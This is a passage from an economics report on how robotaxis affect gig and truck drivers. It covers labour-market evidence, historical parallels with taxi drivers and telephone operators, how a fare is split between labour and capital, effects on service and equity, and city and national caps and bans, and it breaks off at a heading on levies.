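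A connection one standard deviation stronger reduced that share by 0.23 percentage points, or about 9% of its average. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.40 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Among people aged 42 or younger, the share fell by 0.41 percentage points. Younger workers may have responded more because they have more future earnings at stake, but Salman notes that they may also see more about robotaxis online.

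Friends in Phoenix or San Francisco could also pass on other news, such as the state of the local economy. Salman therefore matched each robotaxi zip code with a similar one elsewhere that had no robotaxis, creating a "synthetic" Phoenix and San Francisco. Connections to these matched zip codes had no statistically significant effect on licensing. Connections to the real robotaxi areas also did not reduce Class B licences, which cover buses and smaller trucks, after controlling for fixed differences between zip codes. Local drivers spend more time loading goods and dealing with customers, so automation threatens less of their work.

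These checks make a general economic explanation less likely, but they don't rule out other changes in trucking at the time. New federal training requirements for commercial drivers took effect in February 2022, soon after Waymo's San Francisco launch. They could have discouraged more people in some neighbourhoods than in others, and the more connected zip codes had higher incomes and more graduates.

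Drivers who stayed in the job worked slightly longer. In a national survey covering truck and delivery drivers up to 2021, a connection one standard deviation stronger was associated with 12 more minutes of work a week, about 2.6% higher earnings and fewer drivers with mortgages. Salman suggests that drivers were saving in case they lost their jobs. The higher earnings could also mean employers had to pay more to attract people to a job with an uncertain future.

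In spending records for 2,365 households headed by someone in a driving or related job, the more connected households spent $2.60 (15%) more a month on alcohol and tobacco after San Francisco's launch, a possible sign of anxiety. Their total spending did not change detectably. About half of the people in this job category were factory or other non-driving workers, so this is weaker evidence than the licence data.

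Salman extrapolates the New York result to about 180,000 fewer truck drivers nationwide for each standard deviation increase in connection. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the study compares neighbouring zip codes and measures licences issued in one state. The national survey shows a much smaller fall, equal to 1.2% of the average share of the labour force that works as drivers. It covers a broader group of drivers and ends soon after the San Francisco launch, which may explain part of the difference.

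### Whether gig drivers would react as early

Salman's condition treats displacement as the end of all income. In practice, a displaced driver would usually take another job. If the formula allows for that, a newcomer needs driving to pay more than the alternative by:

*extra pay needed per year = δ × c + (r + δ) × e*

Here *c* is the cost of moving to another job after displacement and *e* is the cost of entering driving. Suppose a new truck driver spends $5,000 on training, would lose $10,000 changing jobs after displacement, and expects a 10% chance of displacement each year. At a 4% interest rate, truck driving would have to pay $1,700 a year more than the other job.

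For someone who already owns a suitable car and can stop driving at any time, both costs are close to zero, so even a high risk of displacement hardly matters and it makes sense to drive while the trips last. Someone who buys a car for the work and expects to lose $5,000 when reselling it would need to earn about $700 more a year, or 70 cents more an hour at 1,000 hours of driving.

Most American gig work is closer to the low-cost case. Garin (2024) reports that the typical platform worker earns less than $2,500 a year and works only intermittently. Abraham and colleagues found that people who started driving in 2016 made an average of $2,110 that year after expenses, and 75% of them also had a wage job. Gig drivers should therefore react less than truck drivers to news about robotaxis, but more quickly once their own pay falls.

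Ride-hailing is more like trucking in places where it takes more time and money to start driving. Between 2010 and 2016, ride-hailing drivers in New York City had to take a 24-hour course, sit an exam, pass medical and drug tests and register the car as a commercial vehicle. Each extra year of Uber's presence raised entry into taxi and ride-hailing work there by about 53% of the average national rate, compared with 78% in other cities that limited taxi numbers. In China, permits for drivers and vehicles, along with leased cars, also give people a reason to think several years ahead before they start.

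### Taxi drivers after Uber arrived

Taxi drivers responded to Uber in all three ways, and their responses varied with income. Using tax records, Abraham and colleagues split people who drove taxis or limousines before Uber into two roughly equal groups, those earning below and above $12,000 a year. In cities with no limit on taxi numbers, Uber made low earners who were still driving four years after it arrived 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year, while high earners mostly stayed.

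Few of the drivers who left because of Uber moved into wage jobs. Uber's effect on whether drivers left work altogether was only somewhat smaller than its effect on whether they left the industry, so many of those who quit had no other recorded earnings. Some may have retired or worked without reporting it.

Four years after Uber arrived, among those who stayed, low earners in cities without taxi limits were making about $600 a year less than they otherwise would have, and high earners about $1,200 less, or almost 7%. In cities that limited taxis, low earners lost nothing and high earners lost about a third as much as those in cities without limits. In New York City, both groups earned slightly more. Because the industry category includes ride-hailing, a taxi driver who switched to Uber counts as having stayed.

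Drivers also seem to have worked longer, driving roughly 80 extra miles a week. The researchers estimated this by dividing drivers' reported expenses by the tax authority's mileage rate. At that rate, 80 miles a week would add more than $2,000 a year in expenses, which is more than drivers lost in net earnings. Their gross receipts therefore probably rose even as their take-home income fell. Longer driving would explain both changes, but so would a switch to Uber, because platform fees count as expenses. Abraham and colleagues treat the mileage figure as only suggestive.

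Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, found a loss of about 10% in taxi drivers' earnings after Uber entered a city, with no significant change in how much they worked. The Oxford Martin School (2017), summarizing their earlier working paper, reports that the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50%, while pay fell among drivers on wages.

The two studies cover different people. Berger and colleagues looked at wage earners to separate taxi drivers from Uber drivers, but most taxi drivers were self-employed. In 2010, the industry had about 42,000 wage-earning drivers and 163,000 self-employed people. Tax records are also more reliable than household surveys on self-employment, so the smaller loss is more credible for the typical taxi driver. The 10% estimate may still be right for drivers on wages.

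Taxi drivers with a suitable car could also switch to driving for Uber, but robotaxis create far fewer openings. Some former Lyft drivers now service Waymo's cars in Nashville, but the depot there will have only about 70 full-time workers, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*.

### Telephone operators after the dial

The replacement of telephone operators is a closer parallel to full automation. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced most local operators with equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves, usually converting each smaller city all at once. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used census records to compare operators in those cities with operators elsewhere, and with similar working women from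 the same neighbourhoods.

The number of young telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city switched to dialling. Ten years later, women who had been operators were 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the job than they would have been without the change. Many operators left within ten years anyway, so this was a drop of about a third from the usual rate.

Older operators lost the most, with those over 25 about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. That drop accounts for more than half of the operator jobs this age group lost. Women of all ages who kept working were in occupations whose typical pay was about 5% lower than it would have been without the change. This measure uses each occupation's median pay, so it misses pay cuts within the same job. Former operators, especially those over 20, also became more likely to move away.

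A US government survey published in 1933 covered 78 telephone operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had re-employed 18, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs, seven on private switchboards and four in factories. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

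Young women who entered the labour market after the change were as likely to have jobs as earlier generations. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, while others took lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that this happened mainly because other employers found uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

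This suggests that people who never start driving will lose less than people who have driven for years, provided that other employers are hiring. Part-time drivers with another job are probably safer than the telephone operators were. The Chinese drivers who support a family on ten-hour days are more like the operators over 25. A robotaxi fleet also grows over several years, which gives drivers more time to prepare than the operators had before the switch to dialling.

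### Driving as a fallback after a job loss

The loss of gig work also affects people who are not yet drivers, because many start after losing another job. Abraham and colleagues found that one year after Uber entered a city, losing a job in a mass layoff raised a person's chance of starting to drive by 23% of the average entry rate. Four years after Uber entered, the increase was 79% of that rate.

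In *Gig Labor*, Fos, Hamdi and colleagues (2021) measured how much this fallback helped laid-off workers. Uber reached cities at different times and accepted only cars below a certain age, so they could compare laid-off people whose cars qualified with those whose cars were too old, before and after Uber arrived. An earlier version, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that access to Uber made laid-off workers 4.8% less likely to receive unemployment insurance and left them with $789 less debt and 3.8% fewer missed payments. Fos and colleagues estimated that unemployment benefits would cost $1.53 billion less a year if Uber operated everywhere.

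According to the Kelley School of Business, the effects were stronger in states with less generous unemployment insurance, which fits the idea that laid-off workers choose between insurance and gig work. In Choi's model of the labour market, gig work lowers unemployment and benefits low-skilled people with few savings the most. Unemployed people who don't qualify for unemployment insurance gain in particular, and they would also lose the most if gig work disappeared.

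In China, many more people already depend on ride-hailing as a fallback. Most drivers in the Chinese survey described earlier had started after losing a job. In *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*, Wu and Wang describe Liu Yi, a 36-year-old in Wuhan who began driving part-time in 2024 when construction work slowed. Another Wuhan driver, Wang Guoqiang, asked what would be left for the poorest workers if robotaxis killed off the trade.

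Economists disagree about how well gig work protects people in a recession. According to MIT Sloan, Fos's co-author Jordan Nickerson said that Uber's effect was larger in cities with struggling economies. The MIT economist David Autor hesitated to call gig work a safety net, because Uber and Lyft shrank more than other sectors in the 2020 downturn. That downturn probably exaggerates the problem, because people avoided sharing cars during the pandemic.

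Robotaxis could make driving a less reliable fallback in any recession. Suppose robotaxis carry 30,000 of a city's 100,000 daily trips, and a recession cuts the total by 15%. If robotaxi owners keep their cars as busy as before, human drivers' trips fall from 70,000 to 55,000, a drop of 21%. If robotaxis carried half of all trips before the recession, human drivers would lose 30% of theirs. The losses would come as newly laid-off people were signing up to drive.

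Someone who has relied on driving instead of claiming benefits may also have little to fall back on when trips become scarce, since gig drivers generally can't claim unemployment insurance. It is hard to establish how many people are in this position. Platforms have little incentive to share the data researchers would need, according to *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net*, from the University of Washington's Foster School of Business.

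### Whether delivery can take displaced drivers

Food and parcel delivery is the easiest move for many drivers, because they can use the same car and often the same app company. Gig work can also take on many new workers quickly. NBER's *The Evolving Role of Gig Work during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that nearly 2.1 million Americans started gig work in 2020, twice as many as in 2019, and another 3.1 million in 2021. Ride-hailing demand collapsed in 2020, so most of that year's newcomers probably delivered food and groceries. But delivery demand was rising fast then, and displaced drivers can't count on that happening again.

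The size of the delivery market gives some idea of how much room it has for displaced drivers. DoorDash, the largest US food delivery app, handled about 2.6 billion orders in 2024. If couriers complete two an hour, that is 1.3 billion hours of work, or about 650,000 full-time-equivalent jobs. This total includes some orders in other countries but leaves out Uber Eats. Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 robotaxis would displace driving work equal to about 6.5% of it.

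In the earlier revenue-sharing model, with a labour supply elasticity of 2, couriers' hourly pay would fall by about 2% if all displaced drivers moved into delivery and riders' spending stayed the same. But robotaxis are concentrated in a few cities, and in a city where displaced drivers enlarged the pool of couriers by 30%, hourly pay would fall by about 8%. Drivers who switch to delivery would therefore pass part of their loss on to existing couriers.

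Automation is also reaching delivery, but on a much smaller scale than in ride-hailing. The company figures below are from mid-2025 to early 2026, so current fleets are probably larger. For comparison, DoorDash averaged about 7 million orders a day in 2024, the Chinese platform Meituan reported a record 150 million orders on one day in July 2025, and China handled 175 billion parcels in 2024.

| Machine | Reported scale | Rough share of the market |
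|---|---|---|
| Pavement robots | Serve Robotics had about 2,000 in the US, and Starship about 2,700 worldwide | At ten deliveries a day each, under 1% of DoorDash's daily orders |
| Zipline's delivery drones | 2 million deliveries since the company began, in several countries | About seven hours of DoorDash's orders |
| Meituan's delivery drones | More than 600,000 deliveries in total | Under six minutes of Meituan's record day |
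| Neolix's driverless vans | More than 10,000, mostly in China | At 1,000 parcels a day each, about 2% of China's parcels |

The vans matter most now, but they compete with van drivers more than with couriers. They mainly carry parcels from depots to neighbourhood stations, and a person usually takes each parcel to the door. Couriers who no longer collect parcels from a distant depot could make more deliveries in a day, but they might not earn more if the delivery company then cut the rate per parcel.

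Pavement robots replace couriers more directly, on short trips in places with good pavements, such as university campuses and dense city districts. Bicycle couriers can also make these trips, so displaced drivers with cars would be somewhat less exposed. Drones fly light orders to suburbs, where couriers in cars make most of the deliveries.

No published study appears to estimate how any of these machines has affected couriers' pay or numbers. The machines handle under 1% of orders, so their effect on a national average would be too small to detect. A study of the campuses and districts where robots are most common would have a better chance of finding an effect.

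In cities with robotaxis, drivers who switch to delivery could end up competing with the same cars. In 2025, Waymo and DoorDash began a service in the Phoenix area in which a driverless car brings the order and the customer collects it from the boot. Customers who live upstairs may prefer a courier who comes to the door, but a robotaxi's owner loses little by sending it on deliveries when few people want a ride.

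## Who gains and who loses

When a robotaxi replaces a gig driver on a trip, most of the money that would have paid for the driver's time goes to the car's owner, unless competition lowers the fare and riders save the money instead. In New York and London, the drivers who stand to lose are mostly immigrants or from ethnic minorities. Riders gain from safer cars and would gain more from lower fares, but some neighbourhoods could get worse service than they have now.

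### Where a $17 fare goes

The median ride-hailing trip in San Francisco cost $16.95 in mid-2026. Gridwise puts the platforms' median fee there at 10.2%, but drivers do not receive all of the rest. That fee excludes commercial insurance, which Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026) puts at 21% of what riders pay nationally. Uber's *Weekly earnings* page also lists government charges, such as tolls and city fees, as a deduction.

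The table divides a $17 fare in three ways. The first column uses San Francisco's median fee, and the second uses Uber's national average, which Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* gives as $5.30 on an average price of $24.62.

| Part of the fare | Person drives, San Francisco fee | Person drives, Uber's average US fee | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's time | $7.85 | $5.92 | none |
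| Support staff | none | none | $2.13 |
| Car, energy and repairs | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.64 |
| Commercial insurance | $3.57 | $3.57 | $1.02 |
| Government charges | $0.85 | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Platform, or owner of the robotaxi | $1.73 | $3.66 | $9.36 |

Only the platform fees and the 21% for insurance come from data. The $3 for the driver's car comes from the earlier example, and the 5% for government charges is an assumption. The robotaxi column uses the running costs estimated earlier for a 4.25-mile trip and assumes just over four minutes of staff time at $30 an hour (the middle of the earlier range) and 50 cents for parts and depot space.

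Other sources support a driver's share within or close to the range in the first two columns. In Portland, Oregon, Consumer Reports compared riders' receipts with their drivers' and found that Uber and Lyft took between 43% and 49.5% of the fare. Everything except the driver's pay adds up to 36% in the first column and 48% in the second. Gridwise's average gross pay of $15.78 a trip is 64% of Uber's average price, which matches the first column, though Gridwise's figure includes bonuses and Lyft trips.

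Some of what riders are charged for insurance may be platform income. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, Uber largely handles its own insurance and says the charge is not tied to the insurance cost of each trip. The charge varies by state. BRG's *Analysis of the Economic Effects of NY VTL Article 44-B* repeats Uber's estimate that mandatory insurance accounts for about 27% of a typical New York fare.

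The $9.36 for the robotaxi's owner is probably too high. Goldman Sachs forecasts a gross margin of 30% to 50% for a company that builds and runs its own fleet, which would be $5.10 to $8.50 on this ride. If insuring a robotaxi cost as much as insuring a human-driven car, the owner's share would fall to $6.81. Using Waymo's previous model would add about $3 to the cost of each ride if the vehicle loses $43,750 of its value each year, as the blog Live in the Future assumes. The owner's share also has to cover research, mapping and head-office staff before any of it is profit.

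These shares are before taxes on income. A self-employed American driver owes about 14% of net earnings in Social Security and Medicare tax, or $1.11 of the $7.85, plus any income tax. A robotaxi company owes corporate tax only on its profits, so one still losing money on research and expansion pays little. Payroll tax on its support staff's wages makes up only part of the difference.

### From labour income to capital income

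Labour income is what people earn by working, and capital income, such as profit, rent and interest, is what they earn by owning things. In the San Francisco column, 46% of the fare pays for the driver's work. Support staff get 13% of the robotaxi fare, so labour income falls by $5.72 a ride when a robotaxi replaces a driver. With Uber's average fee, it falls by $3.79, because the driver gets less of the fare.

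Waymo's estimated 650,000 weekly rides would reduce labour income by about $190 million a year, or $5.72 a ride, if every ride replaced a human-driven one. If half were trips that no driver would have served, the loss would be about $60 million. Some of the wages that offset this loss would go to remote staff in other countries.

The owner keeps the full difference only while fares stay high. If competition cut the robotaxi fare to $10, the rider would save $7 and the owner's share would fall to $2.71. The driver would lose the same amount either way, but most of the gain would go to riders rather than shareholders.

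California offers some evidence on who keeps the saving when costs fall. After the state reduced the insurance that platforms must carry, insurance costs per ride in the western US fell by 20.6% in the year to early 2026. Over the same period, riders' prices there rose by 3.4% and platform fees by 29.1% (Ismail 2026, *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone*). The platforms seem to have kept much of the saving. However, San Francisco's median fee fell by almost half over a longer period that includes this one, so the platforms took less in at least one city than the regional average suggests.

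### Who the drivers are

Some of the most detailed data on app drivers comes from New York, where the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich studied them for the city's taxi regulator in 2018. They found that about nine in ten were immigrants and about one in six had a four-year college degree. Nearly two-thirds drove full-time, and about 80% had acquired their car for the work. About 40% had incomes low enough to qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

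In a 2019 court case over London's congestion charge, a drivers' union cited figures showing that 94% of the city's private hire drivers were from Black, Asian and other minority ethnic groups, while most black-cab drivers were white. *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that self-driving taxis arrived in London in September 2026 and that the city has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers, about a seventh of the private hire total. Private hire drivers, the larger and mostly minority group, are probably more exposed because people book robotaxis through an app, as they do most private hire cars. Black-cab drivers can still pick up passengers who hail them in the street.

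Across the United States, app drivers are a more varied group. In the 2014 survey of 601 Uber drivers, nearly half had a college degree, a higher share than in the overall workforce. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 30% of Hispanic adults had earned money through a gig platform at some point, compared with 20% of Black, 19% of Asian and 12% of white adults. Pew's figures include delivery and other tasks, so they are a better guide to who does gig work than to who drives passengers.

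Most American drivers in the early years had another job. Truslow and Higgins, writing for the Eno Center for Transportation with funding from Lyft, cite a 2015 survey in which 52% of Uber drivers also worked full-time elsewhere and 14% part-time. The survey is 11 years old, and Uber had an interest in presenting driving as a sideline.

Most drivers in the Chinese survey described earlier were their family's main or only earner, so a Chinese driver who loses work to a robotaxi is more likely than an American one to lose most of their household's income.

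### Full-time and part-time drivers

Truslow and Higgins expect robotaxis to hurt full-time drivers most, because a fleet that runs at all hours takes a larger share of trips when demand is low. Part-timers who drive only at busy times would lose less.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet can complete 200 trips an hour, and riders want 400 an hour at quiet times and 1,000 at busy times. The robotaxis then take half of the trips in quiet hours but only a fifth in busy hours. The table assumes that drivers earned $22.50 an hour before car costs and keep working the same hours.

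| Driver | Weekly pay from driving | Loss | Loss as a share of all weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives 45 hours, 15 of them busy, with no other job | $1,012.50 | $405 | 40% |
| Drives 10 busy hours and earns $900 from another job | $225 | $45 | 4% |

Full-timers would probably move some of their hours to busy periods, leaving less work then for part-timers. Full-timers are also more likely to have a car loan or lease that they must keep paying after the trips stop.

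In cities with robotaxi-only networks, by contrast, Uber expects the drivers who depend most on flexible hours to suffer most. For example, a parent who can drive only during school hours can't switch to Friday nights. The average part-timer would lose little, so averages would hide the harm to this group. People who have not yet needed gig driving would lose it as a fallback.

### A simulation of service in New York

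Riders could also lose if robotaxis push human drivers out of the market before there are enough robotaxis to replace them. Castro, Gao and Martin (2024) examined this in *Autonomous vehicles in ride-hailing and the threat of spatial inequalities*, a working paper that UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* summarises. They used the 1.1 million ride-hailing trips that New Yorkers took between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020 to build a simulator that sends the nearest car to each request. They then varied the number of robotaxis and predicted how human drivers would respond.

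With 13,000 human drivers and no robotaxis, 93% of the people who requested a ride got one. As the platform added robotaxis, it tended to give them trips first, since it had already paid for them. Drivers earned less, and some left. When service fell below a set threshold, the platform went back to giving human drivers trips first until it had enough robotaxis to operate without drivers. With 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers, it served 84% of requests, so the share of people left without a ride rose from 7% to 16%.

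Service fell by about 5% in Times Square but by 13% in Stapleton, a neighbourhood on Staten Island. Waits grew by about a minute on average in Times Square and by 20 minutes in some suburbs. In the simulation, people cancel after waiting 20 minutes, so those suburbs effectively lost their service.

Part of the fall comes from having fewer cars. January 2020 had 21 working days, so the sample averages about 26,000 trips an hour, which means each human driver carried about 1.9 trips an hour and each robotaxi about 2.4. A driver waiting for a rider in Stapleton costs the platform little or nothing, but a robotaxi's owner has to recover its purchase price even when it sits idle. The owner therefore buys fewer cars and keeps them where they will be busy.

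A larger fleet would serve more people, and the platform might run one if robotaxis became cheaper or a rival offered better service. The simulation also covers only the middle of the day. Robotaxis could improve service in the same neighbourhoods late at night, when few people want to drive.

Two other studies partly support the geographic result. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulates robotaxi fleets in three cities and compares each trip's delay with the delay expected for its length. Some taxi zones repeatedly got worse service than others, and the gap widened as demand grew and more cars competed for the same roads. A Chicago case study in Wang, Zhang and Ma's *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) found that empty cars gathered in busy areas, but some outlying districts still had good service because few people there competed for cars.

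### Where robotaxis run, and for whom

So far, robotaxi companies have chosen to operate mostly in dense areas that already had ride-hailing and public transport. Uber complains that robotaxis in the San Francisco area have reached some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods but not nearby Oakland, though it concedes that technical limits explain some of the choices.

Human drivers cover a much wider area than robotaxis. Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer* reports that in autumn 2016 Lyft made trips in census tracts containing 99.8% of Los Angeles County's population, though this doesn't show how quickly cars arrived. No one had to map those tracts or build a depot before drivers could accept trips there.

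Robotaxis' need to charge also favours areas near a depot. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) notes that operators often rely on one or a few central depots. A platform that needs more human drivers in a distant district can pay them to go there, but a fleet manager has to check whether each robotaxi has enough charge to get there and back. But people who live near a depot also get the traffic from cars coming and going all day.

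Cheaper fares would help some people more than wider coverage would. *Steering Autonomous Vehicles Toward Equity* models access to jobs and public amenities in Atlanta and Los Angeles. In most scenarios, robotaxis meaningfully improve access only if they charge less than half the usual ride-hailing fare. At $8.50, half of the $17 fare, the robotaxi's owner would keep about $1.30 after the costs in the table. Last winter, only Tesla's fares in the San Francisco area were below that level, and they were probably subsidised.

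Lower insurance costs could help poorer neighbourhoods in particular. Gridwise found that insurance cost 37.6% more per trip in Chicago's 20 lowest-income zip codes than elsewhere in the metropolitan area, although trips were about as long. Insurance made up 18.3% of the price of a trip in those zip codes, compared with 12.5% elsewhere. Safer cars would reduce the largest part of that cost, which would help residents if operators served those zip codes and passed on the saving.

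For now, people who can pay extra or travel at quiet times gain most. Truslow and Higgins report that Waymo's premium over human-driven rides in San Francisco is largest at rush hour, but that its rides cost less than human-driven ones early in the morning, especially on Fridays and Sundays. In Austin in February 2026, Waymo riders waited about 30% longer than Uber riders with human drivers, and their trips took about 45% longer.

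### Safety, and people who cannot drive

Fewer crashes would benefit everyone on the road, including people who never take a robotaxi. Truslow and Higgins cite figures Waymo published in September 2025 on 127 million driverless miles. Compared with average human drivers over a similar distance, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

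Comparing robotaxis with average drivers overstates a city's safety gain from replacing gig drivers. Lyft reports 0.68 to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.33 to 1.38 for all US driving. Waymo's 127 million miles are also too few to compare death rates reliably, since human drivers would have had fewer than two fatal outcomes over that distance at the national rate. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, although Waymo collected it and drove mostly on slower city streets.

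Robotaxis could give blind people, and others who cannot drive, a way to travel alone. They could also remove one kind of discrimination, since there would be no driver to cancel a trip after seeing the rider's name or photograph. The Atlanta and Los Angeles study examines possible bias by human drivers against Black riders, among other factors.

Some riders still need a human driver. Wheelchair users have no way to secure themselves inside a robotaxi, according to Truslow and Higgins. Waymo also required riders to be at least 18 in most of its cities, while Uber and Lyft offered accounts for teenagers. If human drivers became scarce, riders who need help would wait longer even if the average wait fell.

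### Who owns the cars

A gig driver usually supplies both the work and the car. A robotaxi service needs far more capital per vehicle, so companies own the fleets, and their shareholders get whatever profit remains. Several firms can split the work. *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* (Asplund) describes Waymo hiring the company Moove to run some of its vehicles.

Private owners could share in the income if self-driving cars went on general sale. Private cars are in use only about 10% of the time, and an owner could rent one to a platform for the rest. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each owner has a minimum acceptable payment, and these minimums are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value:

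*cars offered = available cars × (rental price − lowest minimum) ÷ (highest minimum − lowest minimum)*

Suppose 10,000 owners have cars available, and the minimum hourly rates they would accept are spread evenly between $2 and $12. At a price of $5 an hour, the platform would get 3,000 cars and pay their owners a total of $15,000 an hour. Those owners would receive an average of $1.50 an hour more than their minimum.

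The arrangement works best when owners and riders need cars at different times. A car parked outside an office all morning can carry riders then, but it is unavailable for the evening rush if its owner needs it at 5 p.m. The platform also has to return each car with time to spare, and long empty drives between owners and riders use up the saving. Total welfare rises when individuals own the robotaxis in the *Ride-Hailing Platforms* model, but the income would go to people who could afford a self-driving car.

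Truslow and Higgins doubt that such cars will be common soon. They cite an S&P forecast that driverless technology will be limited for the next decade to robotaxi fleets in mapped areas and to personal cars that still need some driver attention.

Drivers could also buy robotaxis themselves. On the earlier figures, a robotaxi completes about 7,800 rides a year. If each brought in $17 and a platform took 25%, the owner would keep $5.11 a ride, or about $40,000 a year. A full-time driver in the San Francisco column earns about $31,400 in 2,000 hours after car costs, so owning one robotaxi would pay better than driving.

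The $40,000 return would not last. The company that supplies the driving software could charge for it, and Waymo has little reason to let someone else keep such a large return. New owners would also enter the market and push fares down. If competition reduced the return to 10% of the purchase price, a $100,000 robotaxi would earn $10,000 a year, and a driver would need three to replace the income from driving.

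Financing would be difficult too. A five-year loan of $100,000 at 8% interest would cost about $2,030 a month, whether or not the car was working. Many New York taxi drivers took a similar risk by borrowing heavily to buy medallions, the permits needed to run a yellow cab. They were left with the debt when medallion prices collapsed after Uber arrived. A cooperative that owned many robotaxis would spread the risk of a crash or breakdown among its members, but a fall in fares would affect them all.

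### Which statistics would show the changes

The national accounts, which record a country's total income, could give a misleading picture of the shift from labour to capital because they count self-employed drivers' earnings separately from employees' pay. When a robotaxi replaces a driver, the driver's $7.85 disappears from self-employment income, while the support staff's $2.13 is added to employees' pay. Employees' pay would therefore rise even though workers as a group earned less. A measure of the labour share that includes self-employed people's work would show the fall.

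The most common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same income and 1 when one household has all of it. Household income surveys could show drivers' losses if people fully reported their gig earnings, but the surveys leave out profits that a company keeps and reinvests. Those profits tend to raise the company's share price, so they appear in wealth statistics.

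| Change | Measure that would register it | Measure that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time drivers lose income | Tax records on self-employment, poverty rates | Average wages, unemployment claims |
| Fleet owners earn more | Capital's share of national income, wealth of the richest households | Household income surveys |
| Losses fall mainly on immigrants | City income data by country of birth | National Gini coefficient |
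| Fares fall | Spending and prices by income group | Gini coefficient of money income |
| Outlying areas get worse service | Requests served and waiting time by district | Average waiting time for the whole fleet |
| Crashes fall | Injury rates by district and type of road user | Any measure of income |

Measures of access can also conflict. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (2023) models robotaxis that compete with public transport for passengers with different incomes. In the model, requiring a minimum level of service everywhere narrows the gap in access between districts but widens it between income groups. Hyland and Ahmed (2023), in *Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility*, found that using district data to infer which individuals gained most would get the direction wrong for both age and income. A poor district,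 for example, may gain mainly because its better-off residents use the service.

The $190 million estimated above is less than 0.001% of US national income, still far too small to change any national figure. The effects would appear first in city-level tax records and in data on individual drivers and trips.

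## Policies and how they change the outcome

Governments can restrict robotaxis, tax them, set minimum pay for human drivers, favour apps that use both robotaxis and human drivers, or help people who lose the work. Few policies aimed at robotaxis have become law. The evidence comes mostly from models, from pay rules that predate robotaxis, and from rough estimates like those below.

### Caps, human-operator rules and withheld permission

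A fleet cap limits how many trips robotaxis can take from drivers. Washington, DC, bans commercial robotaxi service and requires a person behind the wheel during tests. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a May 2026 bill that would have allowed paid driverless rides from January 2028, with a cap of 200 cars per company at first. The city's transport department could have raised the cap later.

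Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* that a stricter version of the bill in November kept the limit of 200 cars per company, added a citywide limit of 800, and required new legislation for any increase. At California's rate of 85 driver hours per robotaxi per week, 800 cars would displace 68,000 hours a week, the work of about 3,400 people driving 20 hours each. The District has about 35,000 gig workers, according to Fischer and Reinstein (2026) in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*. The cap would therefore have limited the loss to the equivalent of about a tenth of these workers, or a somewhat larger share of drivers if the 35,000 includes couriers.

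A council committee in Washington, DC, voted down the revised autonomous vehicle bill two days after it appeared (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The existing ban stays in force, so drivers there keep all their trips for now. But they will not get the benefits the bill offered, including a right to bargain collectively and money for retraining.

A rule that requires a human operator in every robotaxi works almost like a ban. On the earlier estimates, a robotaxi costs $1.35 per paid mile and a driver's time costs $1.94, so a robotaxi with a paid operator would cost about $3.29, more than the $2.65 for an ordinary car and driver. Boston city councillors proposed such a rule in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Their ordinance would also keep self-driving cars out of the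 city until officials had studied the effect on drivers' jobs. Boston still had no commercial robotaxi service in November 2026, but the proposal may have had little to do with that, because Waymo was only mapping streets in the area.

New York State does not allow commercial driverless rides, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, though companies can test in New York City with a person in the car. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxi services outside the city, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 after transit workers and app drivers objected, according to Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans for Waymo expansion* (2026).

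Most American cities can't do the same, because states usually issue the permits. In Philadelphia, council members, unions and drivers had to ask Pennsylvania's transport department to stop Waymo (*Activists and City Council want Waymo stopped in Philadelphia*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

National governments have more power to refuse robotaxis. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. In China, according to China Policy, the sociologist Sun Liping argued during the 2024 dispute over Wuhan's robotaxis that creating jobs should come before new technology while work was scarce. Baidu still expanded to other cities.

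The main objection to caps is that a small fleet serves riders badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told the DC council that a limit of 200 cars per company would mean average waits of more than 30 minutes. Its *Testimony* (2026) recommended 600 cars per company, which the institute expected to cut the wait to about 15 minutes with two companies operating. These estimates cover only robotaxis, and riders could still call a human driver, so a cap would harm them less than the estimates suggest.

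A cap can also enrich the companies that hold permits. If more people want rides than 800 cars can carry, the companies have no reason to lower fares, and new competitors can't enter to undercut them. New York's limit on taxi medallions had a similar effect.

### What a levy would raise

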